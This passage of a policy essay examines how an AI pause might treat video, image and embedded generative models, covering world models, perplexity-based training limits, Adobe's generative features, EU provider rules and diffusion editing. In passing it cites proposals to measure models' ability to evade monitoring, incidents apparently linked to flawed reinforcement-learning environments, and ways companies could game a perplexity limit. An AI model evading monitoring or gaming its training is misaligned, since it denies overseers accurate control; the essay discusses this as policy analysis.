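A video generator trained on ordinary footage might reason better than the cube models. Those had at most a billion parameters and had seen only cubes, so they were narrow by any definition. The DeepMind study is better evidence of how broad video models' skills can be, while the cube study is more useful for judging their reliability and how much computation they need. Together, the studies suggest that video models can learn an unexpected range of visual skills, but that those skills are still unreliable and take far more computation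 than the same reasoning done with symbols.

### Video models that train agents and robots

A video model that can't reason well might still help developers build a system that reasons well. A world model predicts how a scene will change when someone acts in it, and many world models are video models that take actions as input. An AI agent can practice inside one, as a pilot practices in a flight simulator.

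Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this with the game Minecraft. They trained a world model on recordings of people playing, then trained an agent, Dreamer 4, entirely within the model's predictions. Mining a diamond in the real game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in only 0.7 percent of attempts, but it had never practiced in the game itself. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 percent of attempts.

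Robots have less recorded experience to learn from. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe one way around this in *DreamGen*:

1. They fine-tuned a video model, in most experiments Wan2.1, on recordings of a robot.
2. They gave the model a starting picture and an instruction, and it generated videos of the robot doing something new.
3. Another model estimated the movements that would have produced each video.
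4. They trained the robot's controller on the videos and the estimated movements.

A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviors with human-guided recordings of only one task, picking things up and putting them down. Its success rate on new behaviors in a familiar setting rose from about 11 percent to 43 percent. That is still too unreliable for most jobs, but the method turned an ordinary video generator into a source of training data for a robot.

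When Google DeepMind announced its interactive world model Genie 3 in 2025, it called world models a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence because they could give agents an unlimited variety of places to practice. Someone who accepts that argument might want a pause to cover large video models even though they only make video.

One argument for treating video models as narrow is that the agent and the robot's controller are separate networks from the video model, so a pause could restrict their training directly without restricting the video model. People can also already download Wan2.1, so halting new video models wouldn't stop them from using it to train a robot. A ban on fine-tuning video models would stop Jang and colleagues' method, but it would also stop an animator from adapting Wan2.1 to a drawing style.

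OpenAI's commercial decisions offer some support for this side. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that the company abandoned video generation, and that Brockman believes its large language models are the right architecture to bet on. Google DeepMind has judged differently, but if video were clearly the quicker route to general AI, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep working on it.

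On present evidence, a pause meant to prevent loss of control can treat video-only models as narrow. The exemption should not cover using such a model to train a general agent. A drafter could write this as a limit on use, so that a film studio and a robotics laboratory could own the same model but have different permissions. Veo 3 was much better at mazes than Veo 2, so the evidence could change quickly, and it would be sensible to review the exemption every year or so.

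### Measuring ability by how well a model predicts text

Another approach is to measure how capable a model is, regardless of what it produces. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and checks the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, the negative logarithm of that probability is the model's surprise at the token. The average surprise over *T* tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

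loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum of log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they had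 reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

The next limit could arrive soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on text from the company's own codebase. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, so the size of the acceleration is somewhat uncertain.

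Developers can measure perplexity during pre-training, which is an advantage over most ability tests. A law could require a developer to stop training when the loss reached a certain figure. That would partly solve the problem of predicting a model's abilities before training.

### Why an image generator has no perplexity score

This test doesn't work on an image-only diffusion model, because the formula uses next-word probabilities and the model estimates the noise in a picture instead.

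An image or video diffusion model has its own training loss, usually the average squared difference between its estimate and the correct answer. Researchers can also use some diffusion models to estimate how probable a particular picture is. But neither number measures how well the model predicts text, and a squared error of 0.7 isn't comparable to a text loss of 0.7. The squared error also depends on how the developer compresses the pictures and how much noise the developer adds.

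A separate limit on that error wouldn't work well either. In the Rubik's Cube experiments, after 1.5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower error than one with 70 million parameters but got only 3.67 percent of frames right, compared with 41 percent for the smaller model. A regulator using such a limit would have restricted the model that was worse at the task. Guo and colleagues found that lower error usually accompanied better reasoning as a single model trained, but that it was unreliable for comparing models of different sizes.

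A perplexity limit would apply differently to the three combined designs. A chatbot that calls a separate image model has a score for the chatbot alone. An image generator with a language model inside may have a score for that component, but the score doesn't measure image generation. A single network that writes one token after another can be tested on text in the usual way. Nguyen and colleagues' OneFlow instead predicts which words are missing from a text, so a regulator would need to adapt the test before comparing it with an ordinary chatbot.

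A perplexity limit would therefore exempt image-only and video-only models without having to define "narrow". That is convenient if the pause is meant to prevent loss of control, but it makes the limit useless against deepfakes, because the most harmful deepfake generator might have no perplexity score.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

Comparing models from different companies is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 on a passage. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models' losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second model appears far more advanced. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of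 characters instead would remove most of this unfairness.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice a trick this crude, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

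In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that it measures only pre-training and leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though it was less capable. Mowshowitz points to the same weakness in OpenAI's figures, which show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite almost three years of progress.

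Kaplan also warns that companies could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its real ability, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks that stage is more likely to produce behavior its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

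Larsen and colleagues share many of these worries. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Even so, they would support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add other limits later. They would much prefer one that also restricted improvements in training methods. Starting with a perplexity limit and adding others later seems right for a voluntary agreement between a few companies. A law would need the other limits from the start, because a company facing a fine has more reason to look for a way around the limit than one that volunteered.

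Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A dedicated image generator would score low on these three measures, even if its pictures were excellent. A network that generates both text and images might score high. A regulator would find out by testing the network itself, regardless of what its developer called it.

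## Generative features inside creative software

Before testing a model, a regulator has to find out which model a product uses. In late 2026, Photoshop's Generative Fill can run on at least six models from three companies. Some Photoshop features that Adobe markets as AI don't generate anything.

### From the click to the model

Suppose an illustrator selects an empty patch of sky in Photoshop and wants a kite there.

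1. The illustrator clicks Generative Fill, chooses a model from the menu and types "a paper kite".
2. Photoshop sends the prompt and the relevant part of the picture over the internet.
3. A server runs the chosen model, which generates a patch of sky with a kite in it.
4. Photoshop adds the result to the document, and Adobe deducts credits from the illustrator's subscription.

Adobe charges one credit to use Firefly and 10 to 40 to use a partner's model. Photoshop itself doesn't generate anything in either case, so the relevant facts for a pause are who trained the model and who runs it.

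If the illustrator picks Firefly, Adobe does both. The tutorial site PhotoshopCAFE lists three Firefly models in the menu and recommends Fill & Expand for work inside a selection.

Companies other than Adobe trained the partner models that the illustrator can pick. According to Adobe's list of partner models, updated on November 10, 2026, Generative Fill can use two of Google's Gemini models and several FLUX models from Black Forest Labs. The illustrator pays Adobe and needs no account with Google. The model may run on its developer's servers or on another company's, under a contract that forbids training on users' content.

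Some models run on the user's own computer. Glyn Dewis' *Photoshop's NEW On-Device AI Remove Tool*, a guide for photographers, describes an option that Adobe added in May 2026 to Photoshop's Remove tool, a brush that erases objects. The user downloads a generative model of just under 5 gigabytes, and the tool then works offline. If the file stores each parameter in two bytes, as is common, the model has at most about 2.5 billion parameters. PauseAI's approval rule for models above a billion parameters, read literally, might therefore cover this tool.

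Adobe owns that model and can leave it out of future versions of its software. Nobody has the same control over an open model. For example, a free plug-in for the painting program Krita lets people generate pictures with Stable Diffusion on their own machines. The plug-in's author could stop publishing it, but existing copies would keep working.

The generative features in Adobe's video editor, Premiere, work much like Generative Fill. Adobe's *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*, updated in July 2026, describes a tool that generates a clip in the timeline. The user types a prompt, can add frames from the existing footage as a guide, and chooses between Firefly and models such as Kling, Luma and Google's Veo. All of these models run in the cloud. Generative Extend makes an existing clip longer. ProVideo Coalition, a trade site, says this feature uploads a couple of seconds of footage because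 the model is too large to run inside Premiere.

In November, Adobe also brought its Creative Agent to Premiere. The agent can adjust the color of an entire sequence or apply an effect to every clip. These edits may need no generative video model, since the agent can operate Premiere's ordinary tools. Yet someone worried about loss of control would probably care more about the agent than about the video generator. The same goes for the assistant in InDesign, Adobe's page-layout program, which can use two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

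### Which features generate anything

Most editing tasks have an older solution that uses ordinary code or a non-generative network. The table lists typical examples. Frame interpolation means creating extra frames between existing ones, usually for slow motion.

| Task | Ordinary code | Older machine learning | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a subject or removing a background | Selecting by color or edge | Select Subject, Remove Background | Not needed |
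| Reducing noise | Averaging nearby pixels | Networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures | Restoration that redraws lost detail |
| Upscaling | Calculating new pixels from their neighbors | Networks that predict sharper edges | Upscaling that invents plausible detail |
| Removing objects | Clone, Heal, Content-Aware Fill | Networks that fill small gaps | Remove tool with generative AI on |
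| Frame interpolation | Blending frames or tracking how pixels move | Networks that estimate motion | Video models that generate the frames in between |
| Filling or extending a picture or clip | Copying nearby texture or repeating frames | Networks that continue simple textures | Generative Fill, Generative Expand, Generative Extend |
| Making a whole picture or clip | Drawing patterns from a formula | Early networks for one kind of picture | Generate Image, Generative Media Tool |

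A rule can't identify generative features by where they run. Adobe's Select Subject can run on the user's computer or on Adobe's servers, but the tutorial site PHLEARN notes that even the cloud version only analyzes existing pixels better and doesn't create new ones. The Remove tool's downloaded model generates new pixels without an internet connection.

Object removal is especially hard to classify. BMCC's *AI-Assisted Tools in Photoshop*, a course page from a New York college, describes Content-Aware Fill as an algorithm that samples nearby pixels and blends them into the gap. In Lightroom, Adobe's program for organizing and editing photos, the equivalent tool is now called Remove, and Adobe's *Generative Remove* describes a separate feature that uses Firefly. But Photoshop's Remove tool combines both methods in one brush. Adobe's *Remove Button/Tool* (2025) describes an "Auto" setting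 that may or may not use a generative model, so a photographer might not know which method the brush used.

If a pause banned the use of generative models, Adobe could keep the brush and disable its generative settings. Photographers would get worse results on complicated backgrounds, such as hair and foliage, but could still remove a power cable from a plain sky or retouch a blemish.

Upscalers differ in how much new detail they add to an image. Photoshop's Generative Upscale can use Topaz Gigapixel, which Adobe describes simply as an upscaler, or Topaz Bloom, which it calls creative. Adobe labels both generative in Photoshop's menu, but sharpening an edge is quite different from drawing new eyelashes.

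A rule that defined diffusion models as models that remove noise could also cover a filter that cleans up a grainy night photo. Unlike a diffusion model, the filter needs a real photo to start from.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not classify a model as general-purpose if it is trained only to enlarge pictures, or only to fill in damaged or missing parts of them, and can do nothing else well. This holds even for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, as it does for the transcription models described earlier.

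The Remove tool's model would probably pass this test. The models behind Generative Fill might not, because users can ask them to draw anything, including new objects such as the illustrator's kite.

### What each ban does to software already on sale

The next table assumes a ban on image and video models of every size. A ban on only the largest general models would leave most of Photoshop unchanged, though it could affect partner models such as Gemini.

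| Situation | Ban on training | Ban on release | Ban on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature already sold | Keeps working | Keeps working | Must stop |
| Software update without a new model | Allowed | Allowed, unless the ban covers whole systems | Allowed if generative functions stay off |
| Swap to a model already released | Allowed | Allowed if the ban covers only models; unclear if it covers systems | No use, since neither model may run |
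| Swap to an unreleased model | Allowed if training ended before the ban | Forbidden | No use, since neither model may run |
| Small fine-tune that adds a style | Forbidden if the ban covers all post-training | Allowed for private use, but perhaps not for sharing | May exist, but nobody may run it |

A software company can withdraw a cloud model from every copy of a program, including old ones. *Firefly Image 3 Retirement* (Bali, 2026) describes Adobe's plan to do this. On April 28, 2026, Adobe removed Firefly Image 3 from Generative Fill's menu in the newest Photoshop. The model kept working in several older versions, but Adobe planned to cut it off in all of them in August. The change did not affect documents users had already saved. A government could let companies phase out a banned model in the same way, giving people time to finish their projects.

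The downloaded Remove model would be harder to stop. Adobe could disable it in an update, but a photographer who worked offline could put off installing the update.

Updates often mix generative functions with ordinary ones. Adobe added both the downloadable model and a way to send files to Firefly Boards, an online workspace, in Photoshop 27.7. A ban on releasing new systems could block such an update, including any security fixes in it, so a drafter who uses that wording should at least exempt repairs.

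Model swaps are routine. Adobe's list of models subject to retirement has eleven entries dated between April and October 2026, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and the Gemini 2.5 models that powered the original Nano Banana. Adobe drops models for reasons that include low usage, quality concerns, expired contracts and developers ending support.

Under a long ban on release, features would therefore slowly lose models, and their makers could replace them only with models that were already out. Companies would probably keep old models running longer if they couldn't launch successors. That could do some harm, because a newer model might be better at refusing to make sexual deepfakes. The ban could exempt replacements whose only important change is better safeguards, but someone would have to check that they qualify.

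A ban on using video generators would also disable some photo-editing features. Photoshop's new Generative Restyle, which turns a prompted edit into an adjustable slider, runs on the video model Veo 3.1 Fast, perhaps because a short video can supply the steps between the original picture and the edited one.

A small fine-tune that adds a style is easier to protect from a pause. An illustrator might make one by adapting an open image model on a home computer. A training ban that covers post-training only above a minimum size, as the MIRI treaty's does, would allow this. A release ban would also let the illustrator make and use the new style, but might prevent them from selling the fine-tuned file to other artists.

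### Who would have to obey

A ban on training binds whoever does the training, which is Google for Gemini, Adobe for Firefly, and the illustrator for the home-made style. A ban on release is less simple to apply because a partner model reaches users in two stages. Google supplies the model to Adobe, and Adobe offers it to Photoshop users. If the ban covered only releasing models "to the public", Google could say it had supplied one business customer, and Adobe could say it had released only a feature.

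It is even harder to say who is using the model, because the illustrator chooses it and types the prompt, Adobe passes on the request, and a third company may do the computing. Adobe makes users responsible for deciding whether a partner model suits their project, but tells its business customers that partner models count as part of Adobe's own products. Contract terms like these can't settle who is responsible under a pause, so the law would need to specify who is.

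For cloud features, binding the company that runs the model makes the most sense, because there are far fewer such companies than users and they can switch a model off. The software company should have a duty too, because it may be the only one the government can reach if the model runs abroad. Users need a duty only when they run a model on their own computers, and the government could hardly enforce it without searching those computers.

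The EU has already worked out who answers for a general-purpose model inside someone else's product. In the European Commission's view:

- If Adobe puts its own general-purpose model into Photoshop and sells it in the EU, Adobe answers for both.
- If Google supplies the model to Adobe in the EU, Google answers for the model and Adobe may answer for the system.
- If Google supplies the model outside the EU and Adobe then sells it inside Photoshop in the EU, Google still answers for the model. But if Google has clearly forbidden its use in the EU, Adobe answers for it instead.

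The last rule would be useful in a pause that only some countries joined. A foreign laboratory might supply a banned model to a software company but forbid its use in the participating countries. If the software company sold it there anyway, it would be responsible and the government could punish it.

If the Commission used its power to restrict access to a Gemini model, Photoshop users in the EU would presumably lose that model even though the Commission had taken no action against Adobe.

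### The one-third rule for people who modify models

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model could also become responsible for it. The European Commission wants this to happen only when the change significantly affects what the model can do or the risks it poses. As a rule of thumb, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

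Training Apertus, the Swiss language model, took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company would become the provider of a modified version only if it used more than about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on the changes.

Fine-tuning a model on a new style uses far less compute than the limit. Adapting FLUX to a new kind of picture took less than 10^20 FLOP in the example given earlier. If the original model took 10^23 FLOP to train, an illustrator could use more than 300 times as much compute as in that example before reaching one third of the original amount. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit, and the rule is not legally binding.

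Many developers who modify a model won't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for most general-purpose models and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for those in the EU's highest-risk class. The EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to that class.

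The limit is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A fixed limit would first affect people who modify large models, even if they changed them no more than anyone else. A modifier who exceeds the limit usually has fairly light duties, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. The duties are heavier if the original was in the highest-risk class, because the EU presumes that the modified version is too.

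The rule works less well for a pause meant to prevent loss of control. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, another company could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it without becoming its provider. That is more than three times the compute at which PauseAI would ban training a new general model. A pause could still use the one-third rule to exempt small modifications, but it would also need a fixed limit on their compute.

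A pause would also have to restrict the original developer's work on its own model after the main training run. The Commission treats all such work as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a pause on "new models" that used this definition would leave open the post-training gap described earlier.

Like other size limits, the rule would do almost nothing to prevent deepfakes.

### Whether to exempt embedded features

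The simplest way to protect Photoshop would be to exempt every embedded feature. Erasing a lamp post from a photo does not bring superintelligence closer, and the maker of a small editing program may not have the staff to track the legal status of every model it uses. An exemption would also give inspectors more time for the laboratories that train frontier models. Without one, photographers could lose a tool halfway through a job and would then have a good reason to oppose the pause.

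A blanket exemption would let people reach a banned model through an exempt program. Suppose a pause forbids a laboratory to release its new language model. The laboratory could license the model to a page-layout software company, which would add it to its program as a writing assistant. InDesign's assistant already works with general-purpose models, so customers would not find this strange. They could ask it about anything the software company's filters allowed, and the laboratory would earn money from a model it could not legally release by itself.

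A feature that returns only pictures would give users less of a model's ability. A user can't easily get a working computer program out of Generative Fill, for example. But image models now write legible text. Adobe lists this among the strengths of OpenAI's GPT Image 2, an option in Photoshop's Generate Image. If the model behind such a feature could reason well, a user might ask for a picture of a whiteboard with the solution to a problem written on it, which would be a clumsy way to use a general model but might work.

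Software companies limit what their assistants will do, and supporters of the exemption could cite those limits in its defense. But the companies also compete to make their assistants more useful, and a pause shouldn't depend on how strictly each company filters requests.

Exempting only certain kinds of program, such as photo editors, would not help much either, because programs gain new functions all the time. Thacker (2026), in *Blackmagic Design releases DaVinci Resolve 21.0*, describes a video editor that added a page for editing still photos. A company could add a crop tool to its chatbot and call it a photo editor to qualify for the exemption.

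A better rule would exempt the feature but not the model behind it. A software company could keep its generative features, redesign them and switch between models, as long as each model's developer could lawfully offer that model separately. Adobe could keep using Gemini and FLUX models released before the pause, but could not add a new model that the pause covered. Small software companies would need to know which models were allowed, but the rule could require model developers to tell them.

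The exemption should also apply only to the program itself. If a pause covers an agent, it should still cover that agent when it operates an exempt program such as Photoshop.

Even this narrower exemption would defeat a pause meant to stop sexual deepfakes. Grok's image editor was an embedded feature of X.

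## How prompting and hand editing mix in one picture

A pause aimed at faked photographs or at artists' lost income might try to cover generated pictures and exempt edited ones. Knowing which program someone used would not separate the two, because a photographer can finish a picture in Photoshop without running a generative model, or can type a one-sentence prompt there and accept the result. Knowing the model isn't enough either, because the same diffusion model can invent a whole scene or soften a few brushstrokes, depending on its inputs.

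### One model, four kinds of input

Stable Diffusion v1.5 is a good example. Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a lighthouse.

| Use | What the illustrator supplies | Where the denoising starts |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | A prompt | Pure noise |
| Image-to-image | A prompt, a photo and a noise strength | The photo with noise added |
| Inpainting | A prompt, a photo and a mask over the sky | Noise in the sky, the photo elsewhere |
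| Sketch-guided generation | A prompt and a line drawing | Pure noise |

Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, a guide for programmers, uses the same v1.5 weights for the first two jobs and a version of the fourth, and its *Inpainting* uses them for the third. Sketch-guided generation needs a small trained add-on but doesn't change the original weights. A rule that let people retouch photos with Stable Diffusion but not make whole pictures would therefore have to restrict the software around the model.

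Newer models can both edit a picture and create one from a prompt without special software. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the models that Adobe has offered in Generative Fill. The software converts the user's picture into tokens and feeds them to the network alongside the tokens of the picture the network is making. If the user supplies no picture, the software leaves those tokens out and the same network creates a new picture from the prompt.

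### Noise strength

In image-to-image generation, the user picks a noise strength between 0 and 1. The software compresses the original picture and mixes in random noise. Higher strengths add more noise and preserve less of the original. The software then removes the noise and decodes the result, as it would for a picture generated from scratch.

The mixture is a weighted sum. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, give the standard formula:

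noisy picture = √*a* × original + √(1 − *a*) × noise

With no noise, *a* is 1 and the original is intact. As the strength rises, *a* falls towards 0 and the noise takes over. The strength also sets how many denoising steps the software runs:

steps run ≈ total steps × strength

With 50 steps, a strength of 0.2 runs about 10 steps and keeps most of the picture. The noise hides only fine detail, so the model might redraw the lighthouse's bricks but leave the tower where it was. A strength of 0.9 runs about 45 steps and may keep only a few vague areas of light and dark, so the tower could move or turn into a chimney. At 1, the original has almost no effect on the result.

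The method needs no special training because the network already does the same job when it starts from pure noise. McCormick (2022) explains that the model treats its input as if it were a finished artwork covered in noise. If there really is a picture under the noise, the model tends to "recover" something close to it.

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method with models that took no text. A user painted coarse colored strokes, and the model turned them into a realistic picture, such as one of a bedroom. Adding more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. Strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings, but a blank white canvas needed more noise because it was so far from any realistic picture.

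The strength setting determines whether the user is retouching a picture or replacing it. A strength of 0.2 can slightly change every pixel, so it doesn't mean that the model made 20 percent of the picture. Adobe's product page *image to image* shows a plain photo of a white sneaker turned into a sneaker floating among flowers against a pink background. At a much lower strength, the same kind of tool might have changed only the texture of the shoe.

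### Masks

Inpainting confines the change to one part of the picture. The mask is a second picture of the same size, in which white marks the area to fill and black marks the area to keep. In RePaint, the method that Lugmayr and colleagues developed, the software combines two versions of the picture after every denoising step:

new picture = mask × model's version + (1 − mask) × original with matching noise

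Here the mask is 1 where it is white and 0 where it is black. Both versions carry the same amount of noise, so the model always receives one consistent noisy picture and can continue the scene across the edge of the mask. The model had not been trained to inpaint and took no prompt.

At first, the new parts matched their surroundings in texture but not in meaning. In one example, the model filled a gap in a photo of a dog with fur that looked like the dog's but made no sense there. Lugmayr and colleagues fixed this by adding some of the noise back and repeating the steps. The results improved up to about ten repetitions.

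Many programs apply the mask to a compressed version of the picture, which makes the mask less precise. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask can't follow a single hair. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes how the decoder then rebuilds the whole picture, including the part the user wanted to keep.

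Developers can fine-tune a model for inpainting, which gives smoother joins. But Hugging Face warns that these models are more likely to change the area outside the mask. The software can paste the original pixels back afterwards, though this may leave a visible seam.

### Sketches, poses and depth maps

Some things are hard to describe in a prompt. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an exact human pose, which a user can specify much more easily with a stick figure. A depth map, a picture whose shades show how far away everything is, can likewise set the layout of a room.

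In *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide an image with a drawing, pose or depth map as well as a text prompt. They froze Stable Diffusion's weights to preserve what it had learned, then trained a copy of part of its network to respond to these inputs. The copy adds its output to the original network's through connections that start at zero, so it has no effect when training begins.

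People who compared five ways to turn sketches into pictures ranked ControlNet best on average for quality and for following the sketch. Hugging Face's *ControlNet* explains that users can adjust how much the drawing influences the picture, and that similar add-ons exist for newer models such as FLUX.

Making an add-on doesn't require a large company. Zhang and colleagues trained one for depth maps on a single consumer graphics card, and its results were competitive with those of models trained on large computing clusters.

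### One invented picture in eight edits

People often combine these methods. Hugging Face's guides, for instance, show how to send a generated picture through inpainting, image-to-image generation and an upscaler in turn.

In this invented example, a photographer makes a book cover in eight edits, counting the original photograph as the first. The generative tools take 50 denoising steps at full strength, and the tourist, the sky and the boat don't overlap.

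| Edit | What the photographer does | Share of the picture changed | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Photograph | Photographs a lighthouse on a cliff as a wave breaks | Not applicable | 0 |
| 2. Crop | Cuts away half the frame | None of what remains | 0 |
| 3. Object removal | Brushes over a tourist, and a model fills in rock | 2% | 50 |
| 4. New sky | Selects the sky and types "storm clouds at dusk" | 40% | 50 |
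| 5. Hand painting | Paints a small boat | 5% | 0 |
| 6. Low-strength pass | Runs the whole picture through a model at strength 0.2, so that the paint matches the photo | 100%, mostly slightly | 10 |
| 7. Upscaling | Doubles the width and height with ordinary code | 100% | 0 |
| 8. Color correction | Makes the whole picture bluer with a slider | 100% | 0 |

### How much of the cover is generated

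The generated share could be anything from none of the cover to all of it, depending on how someone measures it.

| Measure | Generated share |
|---|---|
| Pixels in the areas that a model filled | 42% |
| Pixels that a generative model changed at any point | 100% |
| Pixels that a generative model was the last tool to change | 0% |
| Denoising steps, weighted by area | 62% |
| Main elements of the composition that a model arranged | About 17% |

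The first three figures all count pixels. The tourist and the sky make up 42 percent of the picture, but the low-strength pass also changed the rest. The slider then changed the whole picture again, so the generated share would be zero if each pixel were classed by the last tool that changed it. Ignoring slight changes would bring the second figure back towards 42 percent, but someone would have to decide which changes are slight enough to ignore.

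It would be hard to tell from the finished file alone how many pixels AI generated. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) finds that detectors of inpainted pictures rely heavily on faint traces the decoder leaves in the background when it rebuilds the picture. Across four inpainting methods, edits were easier to detect when the background had changed more. Detecting an edit remains an unsolved problem if the editor restores the original background.

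Counting denoising steps measures the model's work instead. The cover took 110 steps, more than twice as many as generating an entire picture from nothing, which would make it 220 percent generated. Weighting each edit by its area gives a more sensible answer:

(2% × 50 + 40% × 50 + 100% × 10) / 50 = 62%

But the number of steps depends on how the developer built the model. According to Batifol and colleagues, models like theirs typically need 50 to 250 runs of the network per picture, but further training can cut that number. If the photographer had made the new sky with a model that needs only four steps, the weighted share would fall from 62 to about 25 percent, even if the clouds looked the same. RePaint, by contrast, uses 250 steps and ten repetitions, so it needs roughly 2,500 runs to fill a single gap.

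The last measure is how much of the composition (what appears where) the model decided. The photographer chose the viewpoint and crop, removed the tourist and placed the boat. The photographer also asked for storm clouds, but the model decided their shapes and positions. If the cover has six main elements (the lighthouse, cliff, sea, wave, boat and clouds), the model arranged one, or about 17 percent. Counting every cloud separately would give a higher figure.

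*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes measuring a person's contribution to a text by how much of its information came from them. In tests, the score was highest when a person supplied a full text for the model to polish, lower when they supplied only a summary, lower still with only a title, and lowest with only a subject.

The method's main test requires the person's input, the finished text and the probabilities the model assigned to its output. A similar measure for the book cover would presumably need the original photo, the masks, the prompt and a record of the hand painting. A photographer who saved every version would have most of these, but a regulator who found the cover online would not.

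The right measure depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. A rule to protect illustrators' income might reasonably measure how much of the composition the illustrator decided. An illustrator who draws every outline and uses ControlNet to color the drawing has decided most of what the picture shows, even though the model produced every pixel. But this measure would miss some lost income, because an illustrator who used to be paid for a week of coloring might now be paid for a day.

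None of these percentages is much use for judging false evidence. A driver who adds a dent to a photo of a car might change 1 percent of the pixels, but an insurer who pays for the dent loses as much money as if the whole photo were fake.

### Generating without a prompt, and prompting without generating

Software can generate parts of a picture without a typed prompt. Photoshop's Remove tool can generate new pixels from just a brushstroke, and SDEdit and RePaint didn't use text at all. Defining generated pictures as those that come from a typed prompt would spare a drafter from measuring anything, but it would miss pictures made in these ways.

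ControlNet can also work without a prompt. During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with blanks so that the add-on would learn to recognize objects from the drawing. Users can supply a drawing with an empty prompt, and the model infers what the drawing shows, an option that Hugging Face calls "guess mode". A rule about "pictures made from text prompts" would not cover the resulting picture, even though the model generated every color and texture.

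People can also ask for ordinary edits in words. A chat assistant connected to a photo editor could respond to "crop this to a square and make it bluer" by running the editor's own crop tool and color slider, much as Adobe's Creative Agent can operate Premiere's tools. The assistant's language model generates commands but no pixels. If the photographer had used such an assistant for the crop and color correction, the figures for the book cover would be the same.

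Other systems respond to a similar request by generating a new picture. In an example from Batifol and colleagues, a user edits a portrait by typing "remove the thing from her face", and FLUX.1 Kontext generates the whole picture again, using the old one as a reference. This takes 3 to 5 seconds, about as long as creating a picture from nothing. Many requests are for small changes. Of the 1,026 examples that Batifol and colleagues collected from real uses to test their model, 416 asked for a local edit.

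Someone who asks a chatbot to make a photo bluer may not know whether it moved a slider or redrew every face. A law that held users responsible for generating pictures would have to allow for that, perhaps by making the software company tell them which it did.

A pause on image generation should cover the Remove tool when it runs a generative model, but need not cover an assistant that only crops photos.

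### Video

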